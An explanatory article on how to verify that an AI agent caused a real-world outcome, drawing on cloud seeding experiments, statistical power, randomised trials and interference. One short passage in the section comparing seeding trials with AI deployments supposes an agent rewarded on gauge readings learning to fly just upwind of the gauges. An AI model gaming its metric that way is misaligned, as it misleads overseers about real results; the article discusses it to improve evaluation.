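# Verifying that an AI caused a real-world outcome: lessons from cloud seeding experiments

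## What must be shown before an outcome is credited to an AI?

Cloud seeding is the release of particles, usually silver iodide, into clouds to increase rain or snow. Operators have done it since the 1940s, and for most of that time they have argued with meteorologists over how much of the precipitation that followed was caused by seeding. The question is hard to settle because the possible effect is small and precipitation varies greatly on its own. An AI agent is a system that chooses and carries out actions toward a goal with little supervision. Anyone who uses one to work on water supply, road safety or health faces the same difficulty if they want to pay or train it based on real-world outcomes.

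In a hypothetical case, an AI agent directs a fleet of cloud seeding drones over a mountain basin for one winter. It reads the forecasts, chooses which storms to seed and launches the drones. By spring, the basin's gauges have collected an average of 560 millimetres of water, compared with a long-run average of 500, and the operator announces that the agent produced 12% more snow. An increase of that size is realistic, as Utah estimates that its statewide seeding programme increases precipitation by 6 to 12%, according to the trade site DroneXL (2026).

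### Other ways to get 12%

The simplest alternative explanation is that the winter happened to be wet. Suppose that winter totals in the basin have a standard deviation of 100 millimetres, so about two winters in three fall within 100 millimetres of the average. A winter of 560 or more would then occur more than one year in four even if no drones flew. New York City faced this problem in 1950, when it hired the Harvard meteorologist Wallace Howell to seed clouds over its reservoirs during a drought. Howell seeded 36 times between April and December, compared the precipitation on seeding days with what he expected from the previous 15 years, and credited seeding with 15 billion gallons. *Weather On Demand*, in Invention & Technology, recounts that meteorologists were unimpressed because precipitation can vary widely from year to year for many reasons.

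The storms an AI agent chooses to seed may bring more snow than the storms it lets pass even if seeding has no effect. A competent agent sends its drones into deep, moist clouds, which snow more with or without silver iodide. Early rainmakers' results had the same problem because they also chose which days to seed. *Effects of Causes and Causes of Effects* (Dawid and Musio, 2021) gives a medical example in which a doctor prefers one of two treatments for sicker patients, so the treatments seem to differ even if the two work equally well. The bias in the storm comparison grows with the agent's skill at forecasting, which makes a more skilled agent harder to evaluate this way.

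The 12% increase might also come from a change in the gauges, with no change in precipitation. Suppose the old average of 500 millimetres came from ten valley gauges, and over the summer the water agency added two more on a ridge that gets 860 in an ordinary winter. The twelve gauges would then average 560 in an ordinary winter, which accounts for the whole 12%. Snow is hard to measure even with a fixed network. Geerts and Rauber (2022), in *Glaciogenic Seeding of Cold-Season Orographic Clouds to Enhance Precipitation*, list measurement error among the things that researchers underestimated in early seeding experiments.

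### Terms for the dispute

The outcome is the quantity someone wants to change, here the water in the basin's snow. The intervention is the deliberate act, here the release of silver iodide. The counterfactual is what would have happened to the same unit at the same time without the intervention, here the water this basin's snow would have held this winter without seeding. Nobody can measure it, because the drones seeded the basin. The long-run average of 500 millimetres is only an estimate of it, and a poor one if the winter was wet or the gauges were moved. Noise is variation in the outcome unrelated to the intervention, such as the difference between a 420-millimetre winter and a 590-millimetre one. A confounder influences both whether the intervention happens and the outcome, as a storm's moisture does when the agent seeds only moist storms.

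Four more terms deal with chance. The null hypothesis is the assumption that the intervention made no difference, so this winter was one more draw from the same weather as the last thirty. The p-value is the probability, if the null hypothesis is true, of a result at least as extreme as the one observed. For 60 extra millimetres it is about 0.28, which is not the probability that seeding failed. The standard error is the typical size of the chance error in an estimate. Here it is about 102 millimetres, which combines the 100-millimetre scatter of a single winter with an 18-millimetre error in the thirty-winter average. A 95% confidence interval is a range calculated by a method that captures the true value in 95% of repeated uses. It extends about two standard errors either side of the estimate. For the drones' winter it runs from roughly −140 to +260 millimetres, or from 28% less snow to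 52% more.

All four address only chance. If the extra 60 millimetres came from the two ridge gauges rather than from seeding, measuring the same way for thirty more winters would produce a narrow interval around the wrong answer.

The effect credited to an AI also depends on which alternative it is compared with. *The Probability of Causation* (Dawid, Musio and Murtas, 2017) gives the example of Ann, who took two aspirins for a headache. She might otherwise have taken none, or three, or gone to bed with a wet towel round her head, and the effect of the aspirins can't be stated precisely until the alternative is specified. The drone seeding can be compared with at least two alternatives. Any gain over a winter without seeding is the combined effect of the silver iodide, the drones and the agent. Crediting the AI in particular requires a comparison with the same seeding programme under whoever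 would otherwise have run it. In Utah that once meant farmers. Joel Ferry, who directs the state's Department of Natural Resources, recalls in KSL's *Rainmaker touts proof that cloud seeding delivers results* that officials used to phone farmers to switch on silver iodide burners in their yards, and that often someone missed the call or forgot to turn the burner off after the storm. An agent could easily do better than that and still add nothing to what a competent human dispatcher would achieve.

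### It acted, it helps on average, it caused this

People arguing about credit tend to mix up three claims that need different evidence: that the AI acted, that its actions raise the outcome on average, and that its action caused one particular event.

Establishing that an agent acted requires a reliable log. *A Real-Time Remote-Sensing-Guided Decision-Support Framework for Cloud-Seeding Operations* (2026) limits its claim to the action. In this field demonstration, a ground team used satellite and radar data to spot a growing cloud with a lifetime of about 20 minutes, and guided an aircraft to seed it just before it began to dissipate. Because the aircraft released no more than 30 kilograms of dry ice, the researchers did not try to attribute the cloud's later behavior to the seeding.

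A water agency deciding whether to pay for another winter of seeding must answer whether the actions help on average, over many storms. Dawid and Musio call this a question about the effects of causes, and an experiment can answer it directly, at least in principle. Whether one action caused one event is a question about the causes of effects, which is difficult in a different way. Dawid and Musio illustrate the difference with a lawsuit by more than three thousand women who blamed the drug Lipitor for their diabetes. The plaintiffs had to show first that Lipitor can cause diabetes, and then that it had caused theirs. The court held that the first point was arguable only at the highest dose, and that the two women whose cases it examined closely could not establish the second.

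Even a perfect trial only partly answers whether a treatment caused a particular person's outcome. Dawid and colleagues imagine a very large trial that randomly assigned people to aspirin or nothing, in which 30% recovered with aspirin and 12% without. Those rates are enough for Ann to decide whether to take aspirin, but if she takes it and recovers, she can't tell from them whether she would have recovered anyway. The trial doesn't show how many of the people who recover with aspirin would also recover without it, so the probability that aspirin cured her could be anything from 60% to 100%. The lower limit is 1 − 1/RR, where RR, the risk ratio, is the recovery rate with treatment divided by the rate without.

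The same arithmetic gives a much weaker result for seeding. Suppose a perfect trial found that 50 of every 100 unseeded storms drop at least 10 millimetres, compared with 56 of every 100 seeded storms, a risk ratio of 1.12. For a seeded storm that reached 10 millimetres, the probability that seeding made the difference is between 11% and 89%. If seeding never weakens a storm, the probability is 11%, because only 6 of the 56 heavy storms needed seeding to reach that mark. It could be as high as 89% only if seeding pushed some storms over the mark and kept nearly as many others below it, which is far-fetched but cannot be ruled out from rainfall totals alone. *Probability of Root Cause* (2026) uses diet and blood pressure to make the general point that a cause at the population level need not be a cause in a given person, since some people would have had the same blood pressure on any diet.

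Blaming an AI for an outcome requires the same evidence as crediting it. In October 1947 a research team led by Irving Langmuir, a Nobel laureate at General Electric, seeded an Atlantic hurricane with dry ice. Hours later it turned back toward the coast and struck Savannah, Georgia. The seeders denied responsibility and reasonably pointed out that hurricanes had made such turns before. Yet when rain fell across New Mexico after Langmuir had run a silver iodide burner near Albuquerque, he credited the burner with all of the storm's rain because the smoke's path matched the rain gauges. In July 2025 the public blamed cloud seeding for floods that killed more than a hundred people in Texas on 4 July, two days after the drone company Rainmaker had seeded two clouds there. The seeding itself is undisputed, but *Naturally occurring rainfall caused deadly Texas flooding, not a corporation's cloud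 seeding* (Czopek, 2025) reported that both clouds had dissipated by four o'clock on the afternoon of 2 July. The climate scientist Daniel Swain told Science Feedback's *Texas floods not caused by cloud seeding or dam release* (2025) that seeding's influence lasts hours at most.

Rainmaker's *Validation Report* (2026) describes three hours in August when the company's drones burned 19 flares over Alaska's Kenai Peninsula. Its staff afterwards picked out seven radar patterns that matched the releases in place, time and motion, and from these the company calculates that seeding added 57.6 acre-feet of precipitation, about 71,000 cubic metres. Natural rain was also falling, so the figure depends on how much would have fallen in those areas without seeding. The company accounts for this by subtracting the same fixed amount from the radar echo everywhere. If natural rain was heavier inside those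 areas than around them, the calculation includes the surplus in the drones' total. Katja Friedrich, an atmospheric scientist whose earlier work supplied the method's model, said in National Geographic's *Can This Army of Drones Solve the West's Water Crisis?* (2026) that she is sceptical of the numbers Rainmaker publishes.

Traced events also do not add up to a seasonal average. For the previous winter, Rainmaker counted 82 such patterns over Utah and Oregon and 143 million gallons of water. DroneXL converts that to about 440 acre-feet and compares it with Utah's estimate of as much as 200,000 acre-feet a year for the state's whole programme. Rainmaker believes its traced events are a small fraction of what it produced. That may be true, but the rest needs the other kind of evidence, from many storms.

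### How seeding should work

Cloud seeding tries to extract more of the water that a cloud already holds. It doesn't create clouds or moisture. Geerts and Rauber explain the steps. Cloud droplets can stay liquid, or supercooled, down to about −40°C unless they touch ice or an ice nucleus, a particle with a crystal structure like that of ice. Ice nuclei are scarce in natural air, but silver iodide has the right structure and works at about −5°C and colder. Air that is saturated with respect to liquid water is oversaturated with respect to ice, so once some crystals exist, vapour settles on them, the droplets evaporate, and the crystals grow heavy enough to fall. Dry ice instead chills the air to around −80°C, where droplets freeze without a nucleus. Rainmaker's founder, Augustus Doricko, says a typical operation uses only 50 to 100 grams of silver iodide.

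Crews prefer to seed winter clouds over mountains because air rising over a ridge keeps forming new droplets in the same place, so they know roughly where to look. Stable air in the valleys often traps smoke from burners on the ground, which is one argument for using aircraft and drones instead. But weather radar cannot detect supercooled droplets because they are too small, so a drone can release its silver iodide on schedule and have no effect because the cloud has little liquid left to freeze.

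Seeding is harder to test in convective clouds, the tall summer clouds that grow into thunderstorms. They differ from one another by far more than any likely seeding effect, and their growth depends on winds and humidity near the ground that nobody can measure well enough. Clouds warmer than freezing contain no supercooled water, so operators seed them with salt. Salt attracts water, and the droplets that form around it grow large enough to collide with other droplets, merge and fall as rain. In the studies that GAO, the US Congress's audit office, reviewed in *Cloud Seeding Technology* (2024), estimates of the extra precipitation from seeding ranged from 0 to 20%.

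### From a freezer to a fleet

Modern cloud seeding began in July 1946, when Langmuir's assistant Vincent Schaefer put a block of dry ice into a laboratory freezer to cool it and saw the cloud of breath inside turn to snow. He seeded a real cloud from a small plane that November, and their colleague Bernard Vonnegut soon found that silver iodide had the same effect. The military began funding the work in February 1947 as Project Cirrus. New York's seeding campaign followed in 1950. Congress set up an advisory committee in 1953 and arranged research funding through the National Science Foundation in 1957.

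Scientists ran many randomised trials between the 1960s and the 1980s, including the Colorado and Israeli experiments. US federal spending was about $68 million in fiscal 1978 (in 2024 dollars), but the government had cut it by the 1980s because results were inconclusive. States, utilities and farm groups kept seeding without federal money, and GAO counted nine states with active programmes in 2024. Doricko founded Rainmaker in 2023. By August 2026, Utah was putting nearly $16 million into seeding, while Tennessee had banned it and Florida had made it a felony. In November 2026, the Central Arizona Project, a water agency, chose to stop funding seeding in Colorado and Utah amid a wider fight over the Colorado River (Hager, 2026, *Arizona water agency steps back from project to boost Colorado River snow*).

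### Where the comparison with AI holds

Most parts of a seeding trial have a counterpart when a company or agency deploys an AI agent, and the counterparts can mislead in similar ways.

| Seeding trial | AI deployment | What can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Storm or day (the experimental unit, which gets treatment or none as a whole) | Task, clinic or week | The agent takes the promising ones |
| Operator | Developer | Each profits from a good result |
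| Flare log | Action log | It proves action, not effect |
| Snow gauge | Metric | Someone changes it midway |
| Target area, where the operator intends an effect | Cases the agent handles | They were already improving |
| Control area, a comparable place that seeding should not reach | Holdout, comparable cases kept from the agent | The effect leaks across |

The comparison with cloud seeding fails when an AI agent changes during the trial. Silver iodide freezes droplets the same way today as it did in 1947, so a trial from one decade can inform the next. An agent that learns during the season behaves differently in March than it did in November, and an average over the winter doesn't accurately describe it at either time. A developer can avoid this problem by keeping one version unchanged throughout the trial, but the result then applies only to that version.

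Developers can also copy an agent, so one that works in a single basin can be running in a hundred by the following week, with the same mistakes. If all the copies misjudge the same kind of cloud in the same way, their results provide much less information than results from a hundred independent crews would.

Finally, an agent, unlike a cloud, can respond to the position of the gauges. If its reward depends on their readings, it may learn to fly just upwind of them, and the readings can then rise while the basin as a whole gets almost no extra precipitation.

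## How much data does it take to see a small effect in noisy weather?

A water agency that wants to know whether its drones add snow on average needs data from many storms, because storms differ so much from one another. The National Academies' *Evaluation Requirements for Weather Modification* (2003) describes storm rainfall as many small events and a few large ones that supply most of the water. Statisticians call this kind of distribution heavy-tailed.

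When rainfall has a heavy tail, meaning that a few storms bring much of the rain, even a fair comparison can mislead. Suppose a season brings twenty storms, eighteen of 5 millimetres and two of 60, and a researcher seeds ten of them at random. Almost half the time, both large storms end up in the same group. That group then collects 160 millimetres and the other collects 50, even if seeding does nothing. Another dozen small storms would hardly help, because the difference depends mostly on how the two large ones are assigned.

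Real rain days are less extreme than that but still uneven. Israel 4 was a randomised trial that ran from 2013 to 2020 in the basin that feeds Lake Kinneret. *The Israel 4 Cloud Seeding Experiment* (Benjamini, Givati and colleagues, 2023) reports that the median single-day unit brought 10.0 millimetres of rain and the middle half ranged from 4.6 to 18.7. A 10% seeding effect on the median day would be 1 millimetre.

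Usable days are also scarce. The Israeli team included a day only if it met nine conditions, among them cold enough cloud tops, wind from the right direction and an available aircraft. Each winter yielded 16 to 46 experimental units of one or two days each, for a total of 206 after seven winters. Other trials collected cases no faster. Geerts and Rauber count 118 cases in six years for a trial in Wyoming and 107 in five winters for one in Australia's Snowy Mountains.

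### From noise to a number of storms

Statistical power is the chance that a trial detects an effect of a stated size if the effect exists. Researchers usually aim for 80%. To work out how many storms that takes, they need to know how much their estimate of the effect would vary by chance.

If seeding works, it probably multiplies a storm's rain rather than adding a fixed amount, so the Israeli team estimated a ratio. They divided average rain on seeded units by average rain on unseeded ones, then used weather forecasts to correct for natural differences between the two groups. Ratios are easier to handle as logarithms. No effect is ln 1 = 0, a 20% increase is ln 1.2 = 0.182, and the opposite change, dividing by 1.2, is −0.182. In simulations, the logarithm of the team's ratio closely followed a normal distribution, or bell curve, even though daily rain is skewed.

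In a one-sided test at the 5% level, researchers announce an increase only if the estimate is more than 1.645 standard errors above zero. Estimates scatter around the true effect, so for 80% of them to exceed that threshold, the true effect must be another 0.84 standard errors above it. Adding the two gives the power rule's figure of about 2.49 standard errors. A two-sided test, which can also detect decreases, has a higher threshold, so the figure is 2.8.

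Israel 4's standard error was 0.07 on the log scale. Standard errors shrink with the square root of the number of units, so one unit's worth of noise is 0.07 × √206, or almost exactly 1. The number of units needed to detect a fractional increase *e* is then

n ≈ (2.49 × 0.07 × √206 / ln(1 + e))² ≈ 6.25 / (ln(1 + e))²

| True increase | Units for 80% power | Winters at Israel 4's pace | Chance that 206 units detect it | Average estimate when they do |
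|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 190 | 6 | 83% | 23% |
| 10% | 690 | 23 | 39% | 18% |
| 5% | 2,600 | 90 | 17% | 17% |
| 1% | 63,000 | 2,100 | 7% | 16% |

Halving the effect roughly quadruples the data required. The last row matters because, according to Geerts and Rauber, seeding operators commonly argue that even a 1% increase is worth the cost. They may be right, since silver iodide is cheap and water is valuable, but a trial would need more than 2,000 years of data to confirm an increase that small.

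An experiment takes longer if it randomises whole winters instead of individual storms. Suppose the hypothetical drone fleet credited with 12% more snow operates in a basin where winter totals vary by about 20% either way. If the water agency tossed a coin each autumn to decide whether to fly, it would need more than 70 winters to detect a true 12% effect. If it randomised individual storms instead, it would need about 17 winters, assuming its data were as noisy as Israel 4's and accumulated at the same rate.

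### Why planners get the number wrong

Before the trial, the Israeli planners estimated that detecting a 20% effect would take about 300 units, not 190. They simulated trials using rainfall from earlier years, expected 35 to 40 units a winter, and planned for eight winters. Their estimate implies about 60% more variance per unit than the trial had, probably because the trial corrected for natural weather better than planned. The planners had intended to use rain on the coast for this correction, but its correlation with rain in the target area during the trial was only 0.65. The forecasts used instead had a correlation of 0.85. This improvement roughly made up for having fewer storms than planned. With the noise the planners had assumed, the trial's 206 units would have given a 66% chance of detecting a 20% effect.

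The Wyoming researchers planned for too few cases because they assumed too large an effect. They expected seeding to increase precipitation by 15 to 20%, which would take 100 to 150 cases to detect. They collected enough cases for that, but the estimated increase was only 3%, which GAO notes was not statistically distinguishable from zero. Geerts and Rauber say it would have taken more than 1,000 cases to detect an effect as small as the real one appeared to be.

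This kind of optimism is common because, as Gelman and Carlin (2014) explain in *Beyond Power Calculations*, assuming a large effect makes a small study look adequate when a funder demands a power calculation. They also warn against taking the assumed effect from a small preliminary study, because the studies that look interesting tend to be those in which chance exaggerated the effect. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026), a guide to evaluating AI programming systems, recommends estimating the sample size from a pilot and adding a margin. That works for the noise, which even a modest pilot can measure reasonably well, but the assumed effect should come from outside the pilot or from the smallest gain that would change a decision.

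### Significant estimates from weak trials are too large

With a standard error of 0.07, an estimate must exceed 0.115 on the log scale to reach significance, which is an increase of about 12%. If the true effect is 5%, a trial like Israel 4 would detect it about 17% of the time, and the estimate from each of those trials would be more than double the true effect. Their average estimate would be an increase of about 17%, more than three times the true effect.

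This exaggeration can happen without any cheating. The estimates from all such trials, significant or not, would average close to 5%. The exaggeration appears when people look only at the significant ones, as journals, funders and operators tend to do. It gets worse if a developer tests many AI agents and reports only the best one's result.

The last column of the table shows that we can learn little about the true increase from the size of a significant estimate. Whether the true increase is 1%, 5% or 10%, trials of 206 units that reach significance will give an average estimate between 16 and 18%. Even if seeding does nothing, one trial in twenty will reach significance by chance, and the estimates from those trials will average about 16%.

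Suppose an agency believes the 17% and uses it to plan a second trial, for which the formula gives about 250 units. If the true effect is 5%, the trial has only about a one-in-five chance of detecting it, so it will probably fail to repeat the first trial's result even if both teams do everything right.

Gelman and Carlin call the average overstatement among significant results the exaggeration ratio. They find that exaggeration becomes a problem once power falls below about 50%, and that below about 10% a significant estimate also has a serious chance of having the wrong sign. Their main example is a survey of 2,972 people, in which the most attractive parents were 8 percentage points more likely than others to have a daughter as their first child. Known influences on the sex ratio are mostly around 1 point or less. Even if the true difference were a full point, the survey would be far too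 small to measure it reliably. A significant result would overstate the difference about eightfold on average and would have the wrong sign 19% of the time.

Lakens (2025), in *type s and m errors as rhetorical tool*, objects that Gelman has since said he would not use this method in practice and values it mainly as rhetoric. The method is also limited because its result depends on an assumed true effect. But a small cloud seeding trial has low power for most plausible effects. With Israel 4's standard error, power stays below 50% for any true effect under 12%, which covers most of the 0 to 20% range that GAO found in its review.

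### Failing to detect an effect

Israel 4 ended with an estimated increase of 1.8% and a 95% confidence interval from −11% to +16%. This makes a true increase of 20% very unlikely, because a trial like this would then give an estimate of 1.8% or lower less than 1% of the time. The result doesn't show that seeding has no effect there, since an estimate that low would occur about 13% of the time even if seeding truly added 10%.

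Showing that an effect is negligible takes as much data as detecting it. If seeding does nothing, a team that wants an 80% chance of ruling out a 5% increase needs the same 2,600 units as a team trying to detect that increase. The Israel Water Authority stopped seeding after the trial without waiting for that much data. This was justified because it had to decide whether the expected water was worth the money, which didn't require proof that the effect was zero.

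The opposite mistake is to assume that every failed trial was just too small to detect the effect, which an operator can always claim. We can test that excuse by comparing the trial's result with the increase the operator promised beforehand. Israel 4 is strong evidence against a promised increase of 20%, but weak evidence against one of 5%.

### Even millions of people may be too few

Effects can be hard to measure even with much more data than cloud seeding experiments provide. An online advertiser can randomise millions of people within weeks and record what each of them buys. Lewis and Rao (2013), in *On the Near Impossibility of Measuring the Returns to Advertising*, analysed 25 such experiments, on which large American retailers and financial firms had spent $2.8 million in total. Most of the experiments could not establish whether the advertising was worth its cost.

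The difficulty is again that the outcome is heavy-tailed, since most people buy nothing from a given shop in a given fortnight and a few spend a lot. In the typical retail campaign, average sales were $7 per person with a standard deviation of $75. The advertising cost 14 cents a person, and with a profit margin of 50% it had to raise sales by 35 cents a person, or 5%, to earn a 25% return. Detecting that increase would take about 1.1 million people, by the same power rule that gives 2,600 storms for a 5% increase in Israeli rain.

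Some of the campaigns were big enough to distinguish a 35-cent effect, which is a 25% return, from no effect at all. But an advertiser wants to know whether the campaign made money. Breaking even takes a 28-cent effect, so the advertiser has to detect a difference of 7 cents. Detecting a difference one-fifth as large takes 25 times as many people, or about 28 million. Lewis and Rao found that only three of the 25 experiments could reliably distinguish even a 50% return from breaking even. None could distinguish a 10% return from breaking even, and the median retail experiment would have had to be 61 times larger to do so.

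Advertisers can't avoid this problem by analysing sales records without an experiment, because they aim their ads at likely buyers, much as a skilled seeding agent picks the storms that would have snowed most anyway. In one of Lewis and Rao's examples, if viewers were 10% more likely to buy before seeing the ad, the resulting bias is about 600 times the effect the ad needs to pay for itself. In the published paper, *The Unfavorable Economics of Measuring the Returns to Advertising* (2015), they still called randomised trials progress, because the little information such trials give is unbiased.

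### When an AI has enough cases

Many AI deployments don't have this shortage of data. An agent that answers customers' questions may handle thousands a day, and the company running it can assign each question at random to the agent or to the existing service. If the outcome is about as noisy as Israeli rain, detecting a 5% effect takes 2,600 cases. The company can collect that many in a day or two, while the water agency would need 90 winters.

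The cases have to be independent, however. Suppose an agent schedules appointments for 10,000 patients at 20 clinics, and the researchers assign whole clinics to use it or not. Patients at one clinic share doctors, a neighbourhood and flu outbreaks. If those shared conditions account for 5% of the variation between patients, the 10,000 patients provide about as much information as 385 independent ones. Enrolling more patients at the same clinics could never raise that figure above 400, so the researchers would have to recruit more clinics.

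The same limit applies when an agent's work covers whole regions. *Optimized Supergeo Design* (2025), a paper on marketing experiments that randomise geographic areas, recommends 100 to 150 areas to detect an effect of a quarter of a standard deviation. Even the 300 areas in its largest simulations were too few to detect an effect of a tenth of a standard deviation. Few health ministries or water agencies have 300 comparable regions to assign.

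Effects on rare outcomes are hard to measure even with a huge number of cases, because cases where the outcome doesn't occur add very little information. If an AI driving system cuts crashes by 20%, researchers need roughly 500 crashes in total, across trips with and without the system, to detect the reduction. Recording that many crashes may take millions of trips.

With one city, one watershed or one election, the number of units may be one. This matters less if the operator can divide the case into smaller units. A city can let an agent run its traffic lights on randomly chosen days, provided that one day's timing doesn't affect the next day's traffic. A watershed has a few dozen storms a winter. A campaign can randomise which households its agent contacts and measure turnout among them, but if the candidate wins narrowly, there is no second election to compare the result with.

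A trial can also run so long that its result is no longer useful. The National Academies warn that long seeding trials are vulnerable to changes in the weather, land use and air pollution. Proper randomisation can in principle deal with many of these, but it can't keep an AI agent from becoming obsolete. If the drone fleet's agent adds 10%, the agency will need about 23 winters to establish it, and by then the developer will have replaced the agent many times.

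## What does random assignment settle, and what does it leave open?

Random assignment prevents an operator or an AI agent from choosing which storms to seed. Suppose four storms would naturally bring 5, 10, 15 and 30 millimetres of rain, and seeding does nothing. If an agent seeds the two largest, the seeded storms will average 15 millimetres more than the others. If researchers instead pick two of the four at random, there are six equally likely pairs. The seeded average minus the unseeded average is then −15, −10, −5, 5, 10 or 15 millimetres, depending on the pair, and these differences average zero.

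Random assignment makes an estimate right on average over all possible draws, even if nobody has measured or thought of some of the causes of rain, because the draw is unrelated to them. But the researchers get only one draw, and none of the six gives a difference of zero.

Random assignment can by chance give the treated group better natural conditions, as it did in the Israel 4 experiment. Benjamini and colleagues report that rain in the target area averaged 15.8 millimetres on seeded units and 13.3 on unseeded ones, or 19% more with seeding. But a weather model that took no account of seeding had also predicted 17% more rain for the seeded units, so most of the apparent increase was due to chance. After the team corrected for the forecasts, the estimated increase was 1.8%.

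A random draw can also favour the untreated group, and researchers sometimes discover only afterwards that the draw was bad, as happened in Project Whitetop, a Missouri seeding trial of the early 1960s. Cook and Holschuh, in *Comment*, counted this among the problems that were fundamental and not easily resolved. Researchers can't repeat the draw once the storms have passed. They can correct for the imbalance, but if they try several corrections and keep the one they like best, they reintroduce the human choice that the draw was supposed to remove.

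### From a suitable day to a sealed envelope

Israel had seeded clouds in the north for 38 years, based on two earlier randomised trials. Later studies cast doubt on the benefit, and from 2006 new desalination plants gave the Israel Water Authority an alternative to seeding. The Authority appointed a steering committee, including two statisticians, to test whether seeding as crews practised it added rain to the basin of Lake Kinneret.

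The committee set nine conditions in advance for a suitable day. They included cold cloud tops, an available aircraft, a wind of at least 15 knots from roughly the south-west or west, radar echoes within 150 kilometres upwind, and a forecast of at least 2 millimetres of rain over the target area. The rainfall minimum was based on economics rather than cloud physics. Crews would not normally have seeded drier days, because the extra water would not have been worth the cost. The days in the trial brought 79.5% of the rain that fell on the main target area over the seven winters, and the result applies only to days like them.

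Staff opened the sealed envelope containing the next assignment only after they had declared a day suitable. If they had known the assignment in advance, they could have accepted a marginal day when it was "do not seed" and waited for a better storm when it was "seed". The list of assignments would still have been random, but the seeded days would have had better weather.

The statisticians also balanced the list so that seven of every 14 single-day units were for seeding, which prevented a long run of seeded days in an unusually wet month. The staff did not know about this rule. If they had, then after seven seeded days and six unseeded ones they could have worked out that the next envelope contained an instruction not to seed. The trial ended with 103 units in each group.

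The meteorological service recorded rain in 24-hour periods starting at 06:00 UTC, so if a storm became suitable for seeding late in one period, much of its rain would fall in the next. When staff made the decision between 20:00 and 03:00, they therefore combined that day with the following one into a single 48-hour unit. They took the assignment for these units from a separate set of envelopes, in which six of every 12 were for seeding. The team had tested different cut-off times on old rainfall records and found that 20:00 gave slightly less noise. Of the 206 units, 25 lasted two days.

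### Counting units by their envelopes

On one unit assigned to seeding, the ground generators ran but the aircraft released nothing, because conditions never justified it. Almost no rain fell. The team still counted the unit as seeded, following the principle of intention to treat: units are analysed by the treatment they were assigned, even if they didn't fully receive it.

Leaving out such a unit would bias the comparison in favor of seeding. The crew held back because the weather was poor, and nobody would have noticed the same problem on an unseeded unit and removed it. Dropping this one unit would have raised the seeded group's average rainfall by about 1%, in a trial whose estimated effect was 1.8%.

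In the summary of the Wyoming trial by Busto and Kowalski (2015), *Wyoming Weather Modification Pilot Program*, the estimated increase in snow rose from 3% to as much as 17% when the analysis kept only the 62 cases with the most hours of generator use. More silver iodide may produce more snow, but the number of generators running depended partly on wind direction, which may also affect how much snow falls on the gauges. Choosing cases by generator hours can therefore bring back a confounder that random assignment had removed. According to the summary, the higher figure cannot be considered statistically significant.

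Intention to treat underestimates the effect of seeding when some of the assigned days go unseeded. If aircraft fail to fly on one in five of the days assigned to seeding, a true effect of 10% on the other days will look like about 8%. The lower figure is often the right one for a water agency, which would pay for the missed days too, but it is too low for a scientist who wants to know what silver iodide does inside a cloud.

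### Ten thousand other draws

The Israeli team calculated its p-value with a randomization test, which compares the real result with the results from the same data when the assignments are redrawn many times. In the four-storm example, suppose the researchers seeded the two largest storms and saw a difference of 15 millimetres. Only one of the six possible draws gives a difference that large, so the p-value is 1/6. With 206 units there are too many possible draws to list, so the team used a computer to make 10,000, each following the same balancing rules.

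If seeding does nothing, each unit would have had the same rain whichever assignment was in its envelope. The team could therefore redraw the seeded and unseeded labels without changing the rainfall figures, and see how often chance alone gave an estimate as high as the real one. About 4,000 of the 10,000 re-draws gave a higher estimate, for a p-value of 0.40. The test doesn't require any assumption about the shape of the rainfall distribution, which is useful when a few storms bring much of the water.

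The re-draws must follow the procedure that produced the real assignments, including its mistakes. Benjamini and colleagues disclosed that staff used four assignments twice because some envelopes had duplicates. Staff also once took the assignment for a 48-hour unit from an envelope marked "24–48", which meant the 48th of the 24-hour units. The team built these errors into every re-draw, so two units that shared an assignment in the real trial also shared one in every simulated trial. The errors were harmless because nobody had made them with the weather in mind.

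### Stopping early

If seeding worked, leaving half the suitable days unseeded would waste water. The committee therefore planned to check the results after four winters and to resume seeding on every suitable day if the evidence that seeding worked was overwhelming. Checking twice gives two chances of a false positive, so with a 5% threshold each time the overall risk would be about 8%. The committee instead required a p-value below 0.001 at the four-year check and below 0.049 at the end, so the total risk could not exceed 5%. After four winters the estimated effect was slightly below zero, and the trial continued.

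The committee reviewed the results every year. After the seventh winter, it calculated that the final estimate of the increase in rain would have to reach 11.3% to be statistically significant. That would have required an apparent doubling of rain from seeding in the eighth winter. Even if seeding truly increased rain by 25%, the chance of a significant final result was about 0.3%. The committee recommended stopping a year early, and the Authority agreed.

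Stopping a trial because the results look good exaggerates the effect, since a less lucky trial would have continued and collected more data. Stopping because the results look poor can't produce a false claim that seeding works. It could in principle make the estimate too low, but Benjamini and colleagues cite Engel's thesis on this trial, which found that the bias was very small.

The final estimate for the whole target area was 1.8%, with an interval from −11% to +16%. Estimates for three parts of the area ranged from −2% to about +5%. The Authority ended the operational programme along with the experiment.

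Benjamini and colleagues say the result leaves open whether seeding can increase rain in Israel or elsewhere under certain conditions. They tested current practice in one basin. Aircraft took time to fly up and down the seeding line, and switching aircraft often caused delays, so the crews reached only a small fraction of the clouds they could have seeded. Other research suggests that seeding works best in clouds that are naturally inefficient at producing rain, so an experiment to find the largest possible effect might have excluded days when heavy rain was forecast. Israel 4 instead excluded days when little rain was forecast.

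### Two areas that take turns

In a crossover design, researchers choose two similar areas and draw lots each time to decide which one to seed, while the other serves as the control. Israel's first trial used this design. If the same storms cross both areas, a wet storm raises precipitation in both, so much of the natural variation cancels out when the areas are compared. According to Busto and Kowalski, this can cut the number of cases needed by half or more. The National Academies consider the design more robust than always seeding one area and comparing it with a neighbour, because the neighbour's weather may be changing differently.

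The weakness of the design is that it assumes seeding one area does not affect the control area. Statisticians call it interference when one unit's treatment changes another unit's outcome, and random assignment does not prevent it.

Wyoming's trial seeded one of two mountain ranges at a time, the Sierra Madre or the Medicine Bow, and used the other as the control. The Medicine Bow often lies downwind of the Sierra Madre, and *Evaluation of the Wyoming Winter Orographic Cloud Seeding Program* (Breed, Pocernich and colleagues, 2011) listed the possibility that silver iodide from the Sierra Madre would reach it among the uncertainties in the design. This happened in 21 cases, when a particle counter near the Medicine Bow gauges detected silver iodide while that range was supposed to be the control.

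Dropping those 21 cases raised the estimated effect only from 3% to 4%, whereas dropping 18 cases that a computer model had flagged raised it to 9%. Busto and Kowalski's summary explains that silver iodide at ground level may never enter a cloud, while the model directly simulated changes in snowfall. That explanation is plausible, but the researchers chose which cases to drop after the trial, using a method they hadn't specified in advance. The 9% is therefore a reason to suspect interference rather than a measurement of seeding's effect.

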